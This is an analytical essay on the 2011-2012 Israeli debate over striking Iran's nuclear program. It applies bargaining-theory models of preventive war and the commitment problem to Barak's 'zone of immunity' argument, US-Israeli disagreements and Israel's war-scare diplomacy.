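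The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under broad conditions, some settlement that both sides prefer to war always exists, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. Iran, for example, could have promised to stop short of a bomb in exchange for Israel's promise to leave Iran's plants alone. Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

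One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a state can be relied on to keep a promise only while it has an incentive to. Fearon imagines two states repeatedly dividing something valuable. In each round, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts or fights. The rising state will demand more once it has grown stronger. Even if it offers the declining state everything now, it cannot commit to modest demands later. If the declining state expects its position to worsen enough, it does better to fight while it is still strong. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or motives.

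Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple form of the condition. Let $w$ be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, $w + \Delta$ its chance after the shift, and $k$ the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. By fighting today, the declining state can expect $(1-w)(1-k)$ of the prize from then on. If it waits, it will have to give the rising state at least what that state could get by fighting at its new strength, which is $(w+\Delta)(1-k)$, and it keeps the rest. For states that care enough about the future, fighting today is better when

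$$(1-w)(1-k) > 1-(w+\Delta)(1-k), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \Delta(1-k) > k.$$

If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before the declining state prefers to fight. Powell stresses that the shift must be rapid as well as large. When power shifts in small steps, the two sides can adjust their bargain at each step, and neither gains by fighting.

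Much of this fits Barak's reasoning. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects the other side to attack later. Barak told Bergman that an Iranian bomb would keep the current regime in power, push Saudi Arabia and perhaps Turkey and Egypt to seek bombs of their own, and raise the danger of weapons-grade material reaching terrorists. He also said that if Israel fought Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement that Iran supports, a nuclear Iran could announce that an attack on Hezbollah was an attack on Iran, which would "definitely restrict our range of operations". And he asked who would liberate a Gulf state that a nuclear Iran had occupied.

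Most of these harms concern what Iran could do without being punished, not an Iranian nuclear attack on Israel. Iran could have promised in 2012 never to extend its protection to Hezbollah, but nothing would have made it keep the promise once it had a bomb. Barak also told Bergman that Iran's leaders had made wiping Israel off the map a strategic goal. Israel's destruction would be a much larger but less probable loss, and the size of $L$ depends heavily on how much weight it gets.

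Barak's argument places the decisive shift earlier than these theories usually do. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models the spread of a new weapon between two rivals. Once one side has the weapon, the other can no longer credibly threaten war to extract concessions. Immunity would give Iran part of that advantage before it had a bomb. Once its bombs could no longer do serious damage, Israel could not use the threat of a strike to help enforce an Iranian promise to stay at 20% enrichment.

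Inspections, sanctions and American bombers would all have remained to enforce it. Fearon also notes that a rising state can escape the problem by giving up the sources of its new strength, because this protects it from attack in a way that a promise cannot. Barak demanded concessions of this kind in April 2012. If Iran had shipped its uranium enriched to 20% abroad and closed Fordow, Israel would not have had to trust Iran's intentions as much, because Iran would have needed time to rebuild what it had given up.

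Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power between two states. An Israeli strike would have met this definition even if Iran never built a bomb, since losing the ability to strike is itself a shift in military power. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* lists what makes the motive strong: how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a future war is, and its chances of victory. Israel's leaders expected to decline within months and thought a future conflict likely. The weakest part of their case was the chance that a strike would succeed.

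States have had a motive for preventive war much more often than they have fought one. Fearon cites Levy's view that preventive considerations rarely cause a war by themselves. In Fearon's reading of 1914, fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war, but other causes were also needed. According to an article on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have mostly responded to a rising rival by buying weapons, conscripting soldiers and investing in their armed forces.

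Governments have been similarly reluctant to attack nuclear programs. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a bomb while another watches with imperfect intelligence. The watching state's best policy is to attack only when the bomb seems imminent, since the program may stall before then. The paper's data fit this model. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases in which a bomb was thought to be less than four years away and in 1.9% of those in which it was further off, according to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the paper, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. With 219 cases, these percentages rest on a dozen or so attacks at most, but they suggest that governments usually hold back even when a bomb seems close.

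Barak could reply that waiting works in the model only because the watcher can still attack when the bomb is nearly ready. He claimed that Israel would lose that ability sooner. If so, Israel would have to attack at a stage when most governments in its position have waited, with less evidence that Iran meant to build a bomb. Bas and Coe note that mistaken preventive wars can happen even when the watcher waits, and an earlier deadline presumably makes them more likely.

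A government that waits can also overestimate how much time it has left. In a 2012 article, Bas and Coe suggest that President Truman did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb partly because his government expected that to take a long time, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

### What if Iran had not decided?

In the model, striking now makes sense only if the chance of an Iranian bomb is above about two-thirds. At an even chance, the expected loss is 40 from striking and 35 from waiting. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided whether to build a bomb. That assessment is hard to turn into a probability, but it fits poorly with a 90% chance.

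Moshe Ya'alon, Israel's vice prime minister, told Bergman that Iran was "a matter of months" from military nuclear capability. Everyone agreed that Iran's capability was growing, but that didn't mean Iran had decided to build a bomb. Barak responded with the unsupported claim that Khamenei was waiting until he was safe from attack. If that was true, the lack of a decision was not reassuring, because reaching immunity would lead Khamenei to decide to build. The premise that Iran would probably build a bomb rests largely on Barak's claim.

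An attack could also make Iran more likely to build a bomb, because a government that has not decided to build one may do so after it is attacked. If the initial chance is 0.7 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is 48 from a strike and 49 from waiting, so the two options are nearly equal. But if a failed strike makes the bomb certain, the expected loss from a strike rises to 60, and waiting is clearly better. When the initial chance is 0.9, the same effect raises the expected loss from a strike only from 56 to 60, which is still less than the 63 from waiting. The effect therefore matters most if Iran was undecided, because an attack can do little to strengthen the resolve of a country already set on a bomb.

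The main historical evidence comes from Iraq, whose Osirak reactor Israel bombed in June 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the attack had mixed effects. It triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Defenders of the strike can say that Iraq never got its bomb, although the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed were a large part of the reason. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* applied Braut-Hegghammer's finding to Iran as a warning against an attack. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Iran, unlike Iraq in 1981, had already done organized work on weapons before the end of 2003, so there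 was less for an attack to trigger. But Iran also had thousands of centrifuges and people who knew how to build more, so a newly determined Iranian government would have started from a far better position than Saddam Hussein's. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* accepts that precise strikes may halt a program for a time, but warns that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond in ways that make the danger worse.

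### How much a delay was worth

Meir Dagan ran Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, until January 2011. Three days before he was due to leave, he invited journalists to its headquarters and criticized the government for even contemplating "the foolish idea" of attacking Iran. He said that Israel had no military means of stopping Iran's nuclear program altogether and could only delay it "for a limited period of time".

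Barak never claimed that a strike would do more than delay the program, so the two men agreed on that point. They disagreed about how much the delay was worth. If Iran simply resumes work and builds its bomb three years late, Israel has fought a war to gain three years without a nuclear Iran. Those years are worth something, but probably not enough to justify the war. The case for a strike depends on something happening in that time that ends the program for good, such as a change of regime or a lasting agreement.

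The model can account for this if we assume that a strike is certain to cause the delay and that each year of delay brings a fixed chance of the program ending for good. For the strike to reach the break-even value of $p$, about 0.52, that yearly chance would have to be at least 22% with a three-year delay, or 14% with a five-year delay. Both are high for events that outsiders had been hoping for since 1979. Barak, who was more optimistic than most, told Bergman that without a bomb the Iranian regime would not reach its fortieth anniversary in 2019. Someone who believed that could reasonably have put a high value on a few years of delay.

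An attacker could also strike again each time Iran rebuilt. Bas and Coe note in their 2012 article that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated. In the example, three strikes at 20 units each would cost 60, and even a policy that was certain to prevent the bomb would be worth only 63.

Eitan doubted that a strike would delay Iran by the three years his colleagues expected. He put the delay at "not even three months" because Iran had scattered its facilities around the country and put them underground. Bergman does not explain the basis for the official Israeli estimate of three to five years.

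Whether a strike was worthwhile depends on whether it would have delayed the program by three months or three years. With a delay of three months, the yearly chance of the program ending for good would have to be about 95% for the strike to break even. If Eitan was right, Barak had no case for a strike in 2012 or at any time before it.

Neither figure looks right for the program as a whole. Eitan's point about the entrances fits Fordow, but the much larger plant at Natanz was close to the surface, so Israel had a better chance of destroying the centrifuges there. At the rate Iran was installing centrifuges at Fordow in the summer of 2012, replacing those at Natanz would have taken a little over two years. But Iran did not need all of Natanz to make one bomb. If the halls at Fordow survived with enough 3.5% uranium, they could have produced the material for a bomb in about eight months once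 the plant was full. A strike might therefore have delayed Iran's enrichment industry by years but its first bomb by much less, depending on what happened at Fordow.

Dagan also thought Israel had a better way to delay Iran's program. He had pursued what he called a "five-front strategy" of political pressure, covert action, counterproliferation, sanctions and regime change, and he told journalists that mysterious disruptions had pushed back Iran's timetable several times since 2003. In the model, this is an argument for a higher $s$, and a small increase is enough to change the result. Israel should have waited if the chance that these methods would succeed was 40% instead of 30%.

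Three senior military intelligence officers, one still serving and two recently retired, told Bergman that Iran was making progress despite Dagan's efforts. One of them recalled the campaign against Iraq's reactor. In April 1979 Mossad agents blew up equipment for the reactor in a French port, but Iraq repaired the damage within a year, later sabotage failed, and Israel eventually bombed the reactor. On this view, sabotage delays a program without ending it. But Dagan said that bombing, too, would only cause a delay, and sabotage had not started a war.

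### The war that might follow

Dagan expected an attack on Iran to start a war with Hezbollah and with Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, and he thought Syria might join in. He expected missiles to fall on Israeli cities and said, "I know of no solution that we have for this problem." Eitan told his colleagues to imagine just two missiles a day landing on Tel Aviv. Bergman writes that Iran had hundreds of missiles able to reach Israel, that Hezbollah had about 50,000 rockets, and that Israeli intelligence believed Iran and Hezbollah had planted about 40 terrorist cells around the world. Iran had also threatened to close the Persian Gulf to shipping.

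Supporters of an attack replied that Israel would have to face these dangers anyway, and that they would be much harder to deal with once Iran had a bomb. This is partly right, because $c$ should include only the harm that the strike adds. If there was an even chance of a war with Hezbollah in the next few years whatever Israel did, then only about half the harm from that war belongs in $c$. The supporters' argument matches a result from Bas and Coe's 2012 model, in which preventive war becomes more likely when states expect another war later.

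The reply is too strong if it treats the later war as certain. An attack on Iran would start a war that might otherwise never happen, on a date Israel chose. Israel's earlier strikes offered some reassurance, because Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. But Iran had said openly that it would hit back hard, and unlike Syria it had an ally with tens of thousands of rockets on Israel's border.

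Dagan was not neutral, since the main alternative to an attack was his own agency's campaign, and Netanyahu had just declined to extend his term. But he said he had told Israel's decision-makers the same thing just as emphatically, and Gabi Ashkenazi, a former chief of staff of the armed forces, also thought a strike would be catastrophic. When Bergman raised their objections, Barak answered that he and Netanyahu bore direct responsibility for the existence of Israel. He said that when the generals look up, they see the two of them, whereas "we see nothing but the sky above us". This reply explains why Barak thought the decision was his to make, but it does not address Dagan's point about missiles.

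### Whether threats speed up the digging

Iran said it built Fordow in response to threats against Natanz. Bergman writes that Iran had learned from what happened to Iraq and dispersed its installations across the country. If these accounts are right, past attacks and threats helped create the immunity that Barak wanted to prevent. An attack would probably lead Iran to make whatever it built next harder to destroy. The Belfer Center brief warns that bombing can drive a weapons program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

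Barak's public deadline may have strengthened Iran's incentive to finish Fordow quickly, if Iran believed him. When he announced that Israel would lose its military option in about a year, he also told Iran how long it had to hold out before it would be safe from an Israeli strike. A country that intends to attack before such a deadline would do better to keep the deadline secret.

Israel had two answers to the objection that it had provoked Iran into building underground. First, Iran had begun Fordow years before Barak's warnings of 2011 and 2012, so those warnings cannot explain why the plant existed. Second, an official choosing between striking and waiting in 2012 had to take Fordow as it was, whoever had provoked Iran into digging the tunnels. The objection is stronger when applied to the future, because a strike could provoke Iran into more digging, which would make any delay less likely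 to last.

Threats could also improve the chance that waiting would work. In a separate theory of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that a state will agree to give up its pursuit of nuclear weapons only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. They expect such deals early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when the bomb seems near. The other side enforces a late deal by threatening immediate conflict, but it must also offer more generous terms.

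If this is correct, the chance of a peaceful solution, $s$, would have fallen along with the chance of a successful strike, because an Iran that had become immune to Israel would have had less to fear from breaking a deal. If $s$ fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected loss from waiting would rise from 63 to 72. This helps Barak's case, but it also gave Iran a reason to finish its tunnels before it negotiated.

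## Why American and Israeli assessments differed

By early 2012 the American and Israeli governments agreed on most of the facts about Iran's program. Bergman reported in The New York Times that Western intelligence agencies, particularly the CIA, had moved closer to Israel's assessments over the previous year. The two governments still set different deadlines. *Restraining an Ally* records Netanyahu saying in March that the biggest difference was between the American clock and the Israeli clock.

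The American and Israeli timelines differed because the two countries disagreed about what each one's bombs could do to Fordow, which Iranian step should trigger an attack, what Khamenei intended, and whether Israel could count on the United States to act once Israel no longer could. People often conflated these questions, but evidence that settled one could leave the other three open.

### What each air force could do to Fordow

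In January 2012 Israel estimated that Iran would be able to withstand an Israeli attack in about nine months, around the end of October 2012. Bergman wrote that Iran would be able to withstand an American attack in 15 months, around the end of April 2013. That figure also seems to be Israeli, since a senior Israeli security source told him that Israel was telling the Americans they had only six to nine months more than Israel did.

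America's extra time came from heavier bombs and the ability to keep dropping them. Warrick (2012) compared two American bombs in *Iran's underground nuclear sites not immune to U.S. bunker-busters, experts say*, a Washington Post report. The 5,000-pound BLU-122 can pass through more than 20 feet of concrete or 100 feet (30 meters) of earth before it explodes. The 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), built for deeply buried targets, could bore through up to an estimated 200 feet (61 meters) of dirt and rock, though its exact performance was secret and depended on the kind of rock. Since press estimates put the halls at Fordow 67 to 100 meters deep, a single MOP would probably have exploded above them.

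Israel had nothing comparable. The United States had about 20 MOPs and had given none to any other country, according to the National Security Archive. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the only aircraft designed to drop the bomb is the B-2, an American stealth bomber that carries two. Israel's strike aircraft are fighters, and none could lift the bomb.

Two newspaper reports about a month apart gave opposite impressions of whether even the MOP would work against Iran's buried sites. According to The Media Line's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported in January that Pentagon experts thought the bomb could not destroy the most heavily fortified ones. Panetta acknowledged its shortcomings against some of the deepest bunkers, and the Pentagon wanted another $82 million to improve it. At the end of February, Warrick reported that American military planners were increasingly confident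 that they could seriously damage Fordow.

The two reports were mostly answering different questions. The Journal's experts doubted that the bomb could get through to the halls. Warrick's sources conceded that one bomb might fail, but they expected an attack lasting several days to make the plant unusable by collapsing tunnels and wrecking centrifuges, pipes and wiring. Centrifuges spin at supersonic speeds, and a former Pentagon official told him that almost anything that upset their balance, even shock waves or debris, could ruin them. Anthony Cordesman, a defense analyst in Washington, listed air shafts among the outside targets worth hitting, along with the entrances and utilities. (When the United States did bomb Fordow in 2025, it aimed at two ventilation shafts, according to Janes.)

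Some of this confidence deserves skepticism. Several of Warrick's sources were anonymous officials who spoke just before Barak and Netanyahu visited Washington, when the administration wanted Israel to believe that American bombs would still work later. Their main evidence was a series of exercises against similar targets. Michael Eisenstadt, a former military adviser to the State Department and the Pentagon, told Warrick that an attack might be so close to the limits of the technology that it became "a roll of the dice". A stock of twenty MOPs would also have been enough for only ten B-2 flights. If each aiming point needed several hits, as RUSI's *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran's Nuclear Programme* later judged likely, the stock would have covered only a few points.

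An attacker would then have had to find out whether it had succeeded. The National Security Archive pointed to American experience in the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots could see that a bomb had pierced an aircraft shelter but not whether the aircraft inside was wrecked. Damage under a mountain is even harder to assess. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for an air force that can make only one raid, because it cannot return to bomb again when in doubt.

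Warrick's sources thought Israel could hit Fordow with its own bunker-busting bombs but could not keep up a campaign for days or weeks. Israel might collapse the tunnels, but Iran could dig them out, as Eitan had warned. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give the Iranians only "a black eye", while the United States could deliver "the knockout punch" and take out Fordow. He was much more confident with Barak than in his public comments about the American bomb.

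The two governments roughly agreed on Israel's own limits but disagreed more about America's. Warrick reported that American planners thought the zone of immunity, "if it exists at all", was still years away, whereas Israel's estimate was 15 months. If the planners were right, Israel could let sanctions run for years with American bombers in reserve, but by Israel's own estimate, relying on America would gain it about six months.

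Israel's estimate is hard to reconstruct. Bergman wrote that the hall at Fordow was already too deep for the most advanced American bombs, so depth cannot explain why the estimate still gave America 15 months. Barak told him that the United States, too, would lose its option within a year, which contradicts the 15 months. Yet *Restraining an Ally*, which draws on interviews with Barak, reports that he was convinced the United States had a realistic military option and doubted only whether it would ever use it. Barak may have made his remark to Bergman to create urgency, since Bergman was writing for an American newspaper.

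American policy also partly explained the gap between the two air forces. In May 2008 Israel asked for several kinds of arms, which Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, took as a sign that it was preparing to attack Iran. He recommended refusing all the requests because granting them would hand "the initiative regarding U.S. vital national interests to a foreign power". In the earlier example, better weapons would have given Israel less reason to hurry. If they raised its chance of success to 0.8 both now and later, striking now would bring a loss of 38 and waiting a loss of about 27. But Gates was worried about losing the initiative, and the same weapons would also have let Israel attack more effectively whenever it chose.

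### The capability or the bomb

Both governments said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but they set different thresholds. According to *Restraining an Ally*, Israel's threshold was the point at which Iran, with its program hardened and dispersed, could produce a bomb quickly if it chose to, while Obama's was the actual production of a bomb. If Iran had filled Fordow with centrifuges, built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 20% and then stopped for ten years, it would have passed Israel's threshold before the ten years began, without ever reaching Obama's.

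Israelis suspected that Washington had once shared their position but had abandoned it. They told Bergman that the administration's language had shifted from "threshold prevention", meaning that Iran must not have a program from which it could make weapons, to "weapons prevention", which would allow everything short of assembling a bomb. An Israeli intelligence source said he could understand praying for more broken centrifuges or attacking soon, but not planning to stop the Iranians "after they are already there". A March analysis from the Washington Institute found that Israelis were still unsure whether Washington would change its position.

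Part of this disagreement came from the difference between the two countries' bombs. The Americans expected that an attack would still work after Khamenei ordered a weapon, so they saw little risk in waiting for his order. Israel did not expect this, so the two governments could have chosen different triggers even if they were equally determined to prevent an Iranian bomb. The rest of the disagreement was about policy, since Obama's line, unlike Israel's, allowed Iran to remain a threshold state indefinitely.

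American officials also thought the Israelis were looking too narrowly at one plant. In Truthout's *US and Israel Split on Speed of Iran Threat*, a republished New York Times report, one official said the Israeli argument was about an "impregnable breakout capability". By that argument, once Iran had a protected plant, it made no difference whether a weapon then took six months or five years. Another official answered that there were many other ways to slow Iran, such as cutting off its oil revenue, destroying the factories that supplied centrifuge parts, or attacking the places where it would turn uranium into a weapon.

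The Israeli argument, as the official reported it, is overstated. Barak thought a delay of perhaps three years justified a strike, so he could hardly say that five years between immunity and a bomb would be worth nothing. The American list also has weaknesses, because parts factories matter less once Fordow is full, and a weapons workshop could be small and hard to find.

### What Khamenei had decided

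James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, testified publicly to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 31 January 2012 that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon if its leaders, "specifically the Supreme Leader himself", chose to (*Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2012). His written statement was more explicit about Iran's intentions: "We do not know, however, if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons." The Foreign Policy Association noted at the time that this contrasted with what Israeli officials were saying.

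This was an old judgment. Thielmann, in *U.S. Intelligence Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Program*, noted that Clapper used the same words as in recent years on several critical points, and that little fundamental had changed since a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate. That estimate, as Zenko summarizes it, found with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that the halt lasted until mid-2007. Iran's capability had grown a great deal since then, and an Israeli could fairly have complained that the agencies' view of its intentions had hardly changed. But greater capability is weak evidence of a decision to build a weapon, especially if Iran aimed to keep the option open, as Clapper believed.

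The Americans and Israelis disagreed despite regular contact. David Petraeus, the director of the CIA, told the same hearing that he had talked with Barak almost monthly since taking the job. By the summer Barak agreed publicly that Khamenei had not yet ordered a weapon, but he and the Americans differed over why. Barak thought Khamenei was only waiting until it was safe to order one. Clapper told another Senate committee that Khamenei would decide by weighing costs and benefits, which meant that sanctions might still change his decision.

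Barak's theory gives his case limited support. He had said in April that only fear of the American response was holding Khamenei back. If so, becoming immune to an Israeli attack would not have been enough to free Khamenei to give the order. He would also have had to become immune to an American attack or conclude that one would never come. So even on Barak's reading, much depended on how credible the American threat was, and Barak did not find it very credible.

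### Whether America would act

Barak told Obama in 2012 that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship". He meant that no leader could commit to what he would do in a year or two, because he would have to judge the situation at that time with his own country's interests in mind. Israel's problem, he said, was that "we can't be sure our friend will show up". This is Fearon's commitment problem, applied to an ally instead of an enemy.

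The United States also had less to lose from an Iranian bomb than Israel did, which in the model means a smaller loss $L$. Barak later called stopping the bomb a "vital interest" for Israel and only "an important interest" for the United States. A war might also have harmed the United States more than Israel was allowing for. American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, the economy was recovering from the 2008 financial crisis, an election was due in November, and war in the Gulf could push up the price of oil. An American president could have agreed with every Israeli estimate about Fordow and still decided against a strike. Martin Indyk, a former American ambassador to Israel, told the reporters whose article Truthout republished that no amount of consultation could remove this difference.

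Panetta conceded in his memoirs that Israel had to trust America to act when the time came, even if Israel faced the graver threat, and wrote, "That's a lot of trust to place in an ally". Israel also stood to lose influence. Washington had to take Israel's views into account while Israel could still attack Iran, but without a military option Israel "would no longer be an actor", in a phrase that *Restraining an Ally* quotes. Israel would then have depended on an American promise that its loss of influence might have made less reliable.

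Israel had waited for American consent before. In May 1967 Meir Amit, then the head of the Mossad, told the CIA's chief in Tel Aviv that Israel should attack the Egyptian forces massing in Sinai. The CIA chief warned that the United States would land troops to help whichever state was attacked. Israel's cabinet held back, Amit flew to Washington, and he returned with what he took for "a flickering green light". The cabinet decided on war the next day. Bergman, who tells the story, thought it strikingly similar to the argument over Iran, but Barak rejected the comparison and said that relations had become far closer. The cases also differed because Israel could still attack Egypt after waiting for an answer in 1967, whereas Barak believed that if Israel waited in 2012 it would lose the ability to attack Iran.

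### Adding an ally to the model

In the earlier example, once the window was closing and Israel had nobody to rely on, striking now had an expected loss of 56 and waiting one of 63. Now suppose that if sanctions and diplomacy fail, the United States attacks later with probability $r$. Let an American strike cost Israel $c_a = 10$, half as much as its own, and let it succeed with probability $p_a = 0.8$. If the Americans attack, Israel's expected loss is $10 + 0.2 \times 90 = 28$. If they don't, it is 90. Allowing for the 30% chance that waiting solves the problem peacefully, the expected loss from waiting is

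$$0.7\,\bigl[\,28r + 90(1-r)\,\bigr] = 63 - 43.4\,r,$$

which falls below 56 once $r$ exceeds $7/43.4$, or about 0.16. In general, waiting is better when

$$r > \frac{qL\,(p-s) - c}{(1-s)\,(p_a\,qL - c_a)}.$$

The numerator is the advantage to Israel of striking now if it has no ally. The denominator is how much an American strike would be worth to Israel if Israel waited and the strike were certain to come once diplomacy failed.

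With these numbers, Israel should wait if it thinks there is even a one-in-six chance that the Americans would act. Barak could accept that and still favor striking because, by his later account, he knew from senior members of the administration that American action was "extremely unlikely to happen". If he put the chance at 5% and Obama's advisers put it at 50%, they would have reached opposite conclusions even if they agreed about the state of Iran's nuclear program.

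The figure of 0.16 is low mainly because striking and waiting were nearly equal to begin with. The next table shows how quickly it changes.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if American action is likelier than |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Chance of a bomb if nothing stops it is 0.7, not 0.9 | 3% |
| American strike works half the time | 29% |
| Waiting solves the problem 20% of the time, not 30% | 32% |
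| A bomb would be twice as harmful to Israel | 36% |
| Israeli strike works 70% of the time, not 60% | 37% |
| The last three changes together | 65% |

Someone slightly more worried about the bomb, more optimistic about Israel's air force and less optimistic about sanctions would want to be fairly sure the Americans would act before choosing to wait. The example therefore can't show that Israel was wrong to distrust Obama. It does show that the severity of the threat alone can't justify an early Israeli strike, because an existential threat is a reason to want the best available attack, which may be the American one. Even if a bomb would do so much harm that the drawbacks of both strikes barely matter, the chance of American action needed to justify waiting rises only to 54%, because the American strike is more likely to work.

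The value of $r$ also depended on the other three disagreements. If Israel was right that America had only 15 months, Obama would have had to attack by about April 2013. But his threshold for attacking was Iran building a bomb, and his intelligence agencies did not know whether Khamenei would ever order one, so he might well have let that date pass. On Israel's timetable, then, $r$ could be close to zero even if Obama was sincere. The Pentagon's timetable of years gave him much longer to see whether Iran would build a bomb.

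The model so far assumes that the United States would stay out if Israel struck and failed. If the Americans would be as willing to step in after a failed strike as after failed diplomacy, waiting is better only when $r$ exceeds about 0.38. If a failed strike were certain to bring them in, the expected loss from striking would fall to $20 + 0.4 \times 28$, or about 31, and Israel should wait only if it was at least 73% sure that they would act if diplomacy failed. An ally that doubts its partner's promise to act can therefore gain by striking first if a failed strike would draw the partner in.

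Americans saw this danger, which scholars of alliances call entrapment. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that many in government would think the purpose of an Israeli raid was to put the United States at war with Iran. Barak recalled that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu sounded him out about attacking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel compelled to support Israel or at least not to criticize it. This is only Barak's recollection, and it concerns what an adviser said, not Netanyahu himself. Even if the timing had worked, an angry Obama might later have punished Israel for trapping him, and Israel depended on the United States for much more than help against Iran.

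### Disagreement within each country

Neither country was united. *Restraining an Ally* reports that the heads of Israel's security services opposed a unilateral strike, and that Barak and Netanyahu knew some of them were talking to their American counterparts every day. Dagan and Ashkenazi had also spoken against a strike after leaving office. Dagan expected one to delay Iran's nuclear program only briefly and to start a long war. These officials had access to Israeli intelligence and had spent their careers defending Israel, so neither ignorance nor indifference to its survival can explain their view.

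Shimon Peres, Israel's president, disagreed with Barak about how far Israel could trust the United States. He said in August 2012 that Israel clearly could not deal with Iran's nuclear program alone, and that talking with Obama had convinced him Israel could rely on him. Obama had given Peres a medal two months earlier and had reasons to cultivate him, but Peres had also dealt with American governments for decades. In the model, his position amounts to a higher $r$ and a lower $p$, each of which favors waiting.

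Even Barak and Netanyahu, the two men most associated with the threat to strike, did not reason in the same way. Bergman reported that Barak rejected Netanyahu's comparison of Iran's president with Hitler and accepted that Iran had reasons for wanting a bomb besides destroying Israel. American officials noticed that Netanyahu did not publicly favor the phrase "zone of immunity". A leader who expects a second Holocaust has less need to estimate carefully when the window for a strike closes than one who is comparing a strike with other ways of dealing with the danger.

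Mitt Romney and other Republican presidential candidates pledged full support for Israel in any military confrontation with Iran. Matthew Kroenig, who had advised the Pentagon on Iran until July 2011, told Bergman that Israel was right about the timeline and that the coming year would be critical. He said that nobody wanted a military strike but that it was the most likely outcome. He urged the United States to take the option more seriously and start building international support and a legal case for it. If Obama had taken this advice, he would have moved closer to a war he wanted to avoid, but he would also have given Israel less reason to start one alone.

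## What the argument achieved in 2011 and 2012

Israel did not attack Iran in 2012, but for about a year Barak and Netanyahu led American officials to think that an attack might be imminent. The Obama administration changed its policy partly to prevent one. The political scientist Daniel Sobelman, who interviewed Israeli and American officials for *Restraining an Ally*, calls this a war scare that Israel created to gain bargaining power over the United States.

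Israel wanted Washington to impose much harsher sanctions, aimed at Iran's central bank and oil exports, and to threaten force explicitly enough for Iran to believe it. In November 2011, Ron Ben-Yishai, a well-connected Israeli military analyst, described Israel's message as a warning that if the great powers did not impose painful sanctions, Israel would have to act, "and then we will all pay the price".

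A threat like this can work even on an ally that doubts it. Suppose American officials think the chance of an Israeli strike is $b$ if they do nothing and $b'$ if they make some concession. If the resulting war would cost the United States $W$ and the concession costs $k$, conceding is worthwhile when

$$k < (b - b')\,W.$$

With $W = 100$, a concession that lowers the chance from 30% to 20% is worth making if the resulting loss to the United States is below 10. Only the American estimate of $b$ matters, so a bluff that Washington believes works as well as a real plan. Barak's deadline made the pressure urgent because Israel could claim it had no time to wait for a slower American policy. But the United States also had an incentive to lower $b$ in the way least damaging to itself, and some of the ways it found gave Israel very little.

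### How Israel made an attack look likely

When Daniel Shapiro became American ambassador to Israel in the summer of 2011, he found the two countries' security officials coordinating their approach to Iran, but that changed within three months.

During 2011 Netanyahu ordered the armed forces and the Mossad to get ready to attack Iran at 15 days' notice. Tamir Pardo, Dagan's successor as head of the Mossad, revealed the order on Israeli television in 2018. Ynetnews' *Ex-Israeli spy chief* described it as an order to prepare to attack within 15 days, while Israel Hayom's *Ex-Mossad chief* (2018) described it as an order to finalize plans that Israel could carry out within 15 days of a further order. A government could stay ready in the second sense for months, which would help explain why no attack followed.

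American intelligence was bound to notice preparations on that scale. It saw Israel put pilots on alert. Late in 2011 it reportedly detected Israeli aircraft flying in and out of Iranian airspace, apparently rehearsing a commando raid, and the United States sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. Barak later told Sobelman that Israel had assumed the Americans were watching. The Americans could see that Israel was preparing, but could not tell whether or when it would attack. Shapiro thought Israel could have surprised them, giving no more than an hour or two's notice.

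Israel's refusal to promise a warning made this uncertainty worse. Panetta asked for one when he visited in October 2011, and Israel turned him down, although it had apparently given such assurances before. In January 2012 Barak told him Israel was calling off a joint military exercise planned for May. Barak said Israel had not decided whether to strike, but he could not "in good conscience" hide the discussions from its best ally. By Barak's account, Panetta then asked for two weeks' warning. Barak refused to promise even 24 hours, though he said Israel would give enough notice to keep American soldiers in the region safe.

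Officials gave Israelis a calmer account, saying that the two countries had jointly postponed the exercise to save money and avoid looking warlike. Barak said on army radio that a decision to attack was "very far off". Sobelman thinks Barak deliberately sent different signals to different audiences. The private signal worked, since Panetta soon told The Washington Post that there was a "strong likelihood" of an Israeli strike within months.

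Israeli leaders also used the press. In October 2011 Alex Fishman, a veteran analyst at the newspaper Yediot Aharonot, wrote that Netanyahu had agreed to a prisoner exchange with Hamas so that he could turn to something bigger involving Iran. Sobelman treats the column as the start of an official effort to provoke public debate. In March 2012 Israel Hayom, a newspaper close to Netanyahu, printed its editor's call for an attack beside a photograph of Israeli fighter jets over Auschwitz. Clapper suspected that Israel had planted Bergman's article in The New York Times. He had no proof, and the article covered Dagan's and Eitan's objections at length, but Bergman did conclude that Israel would strike in 2012.

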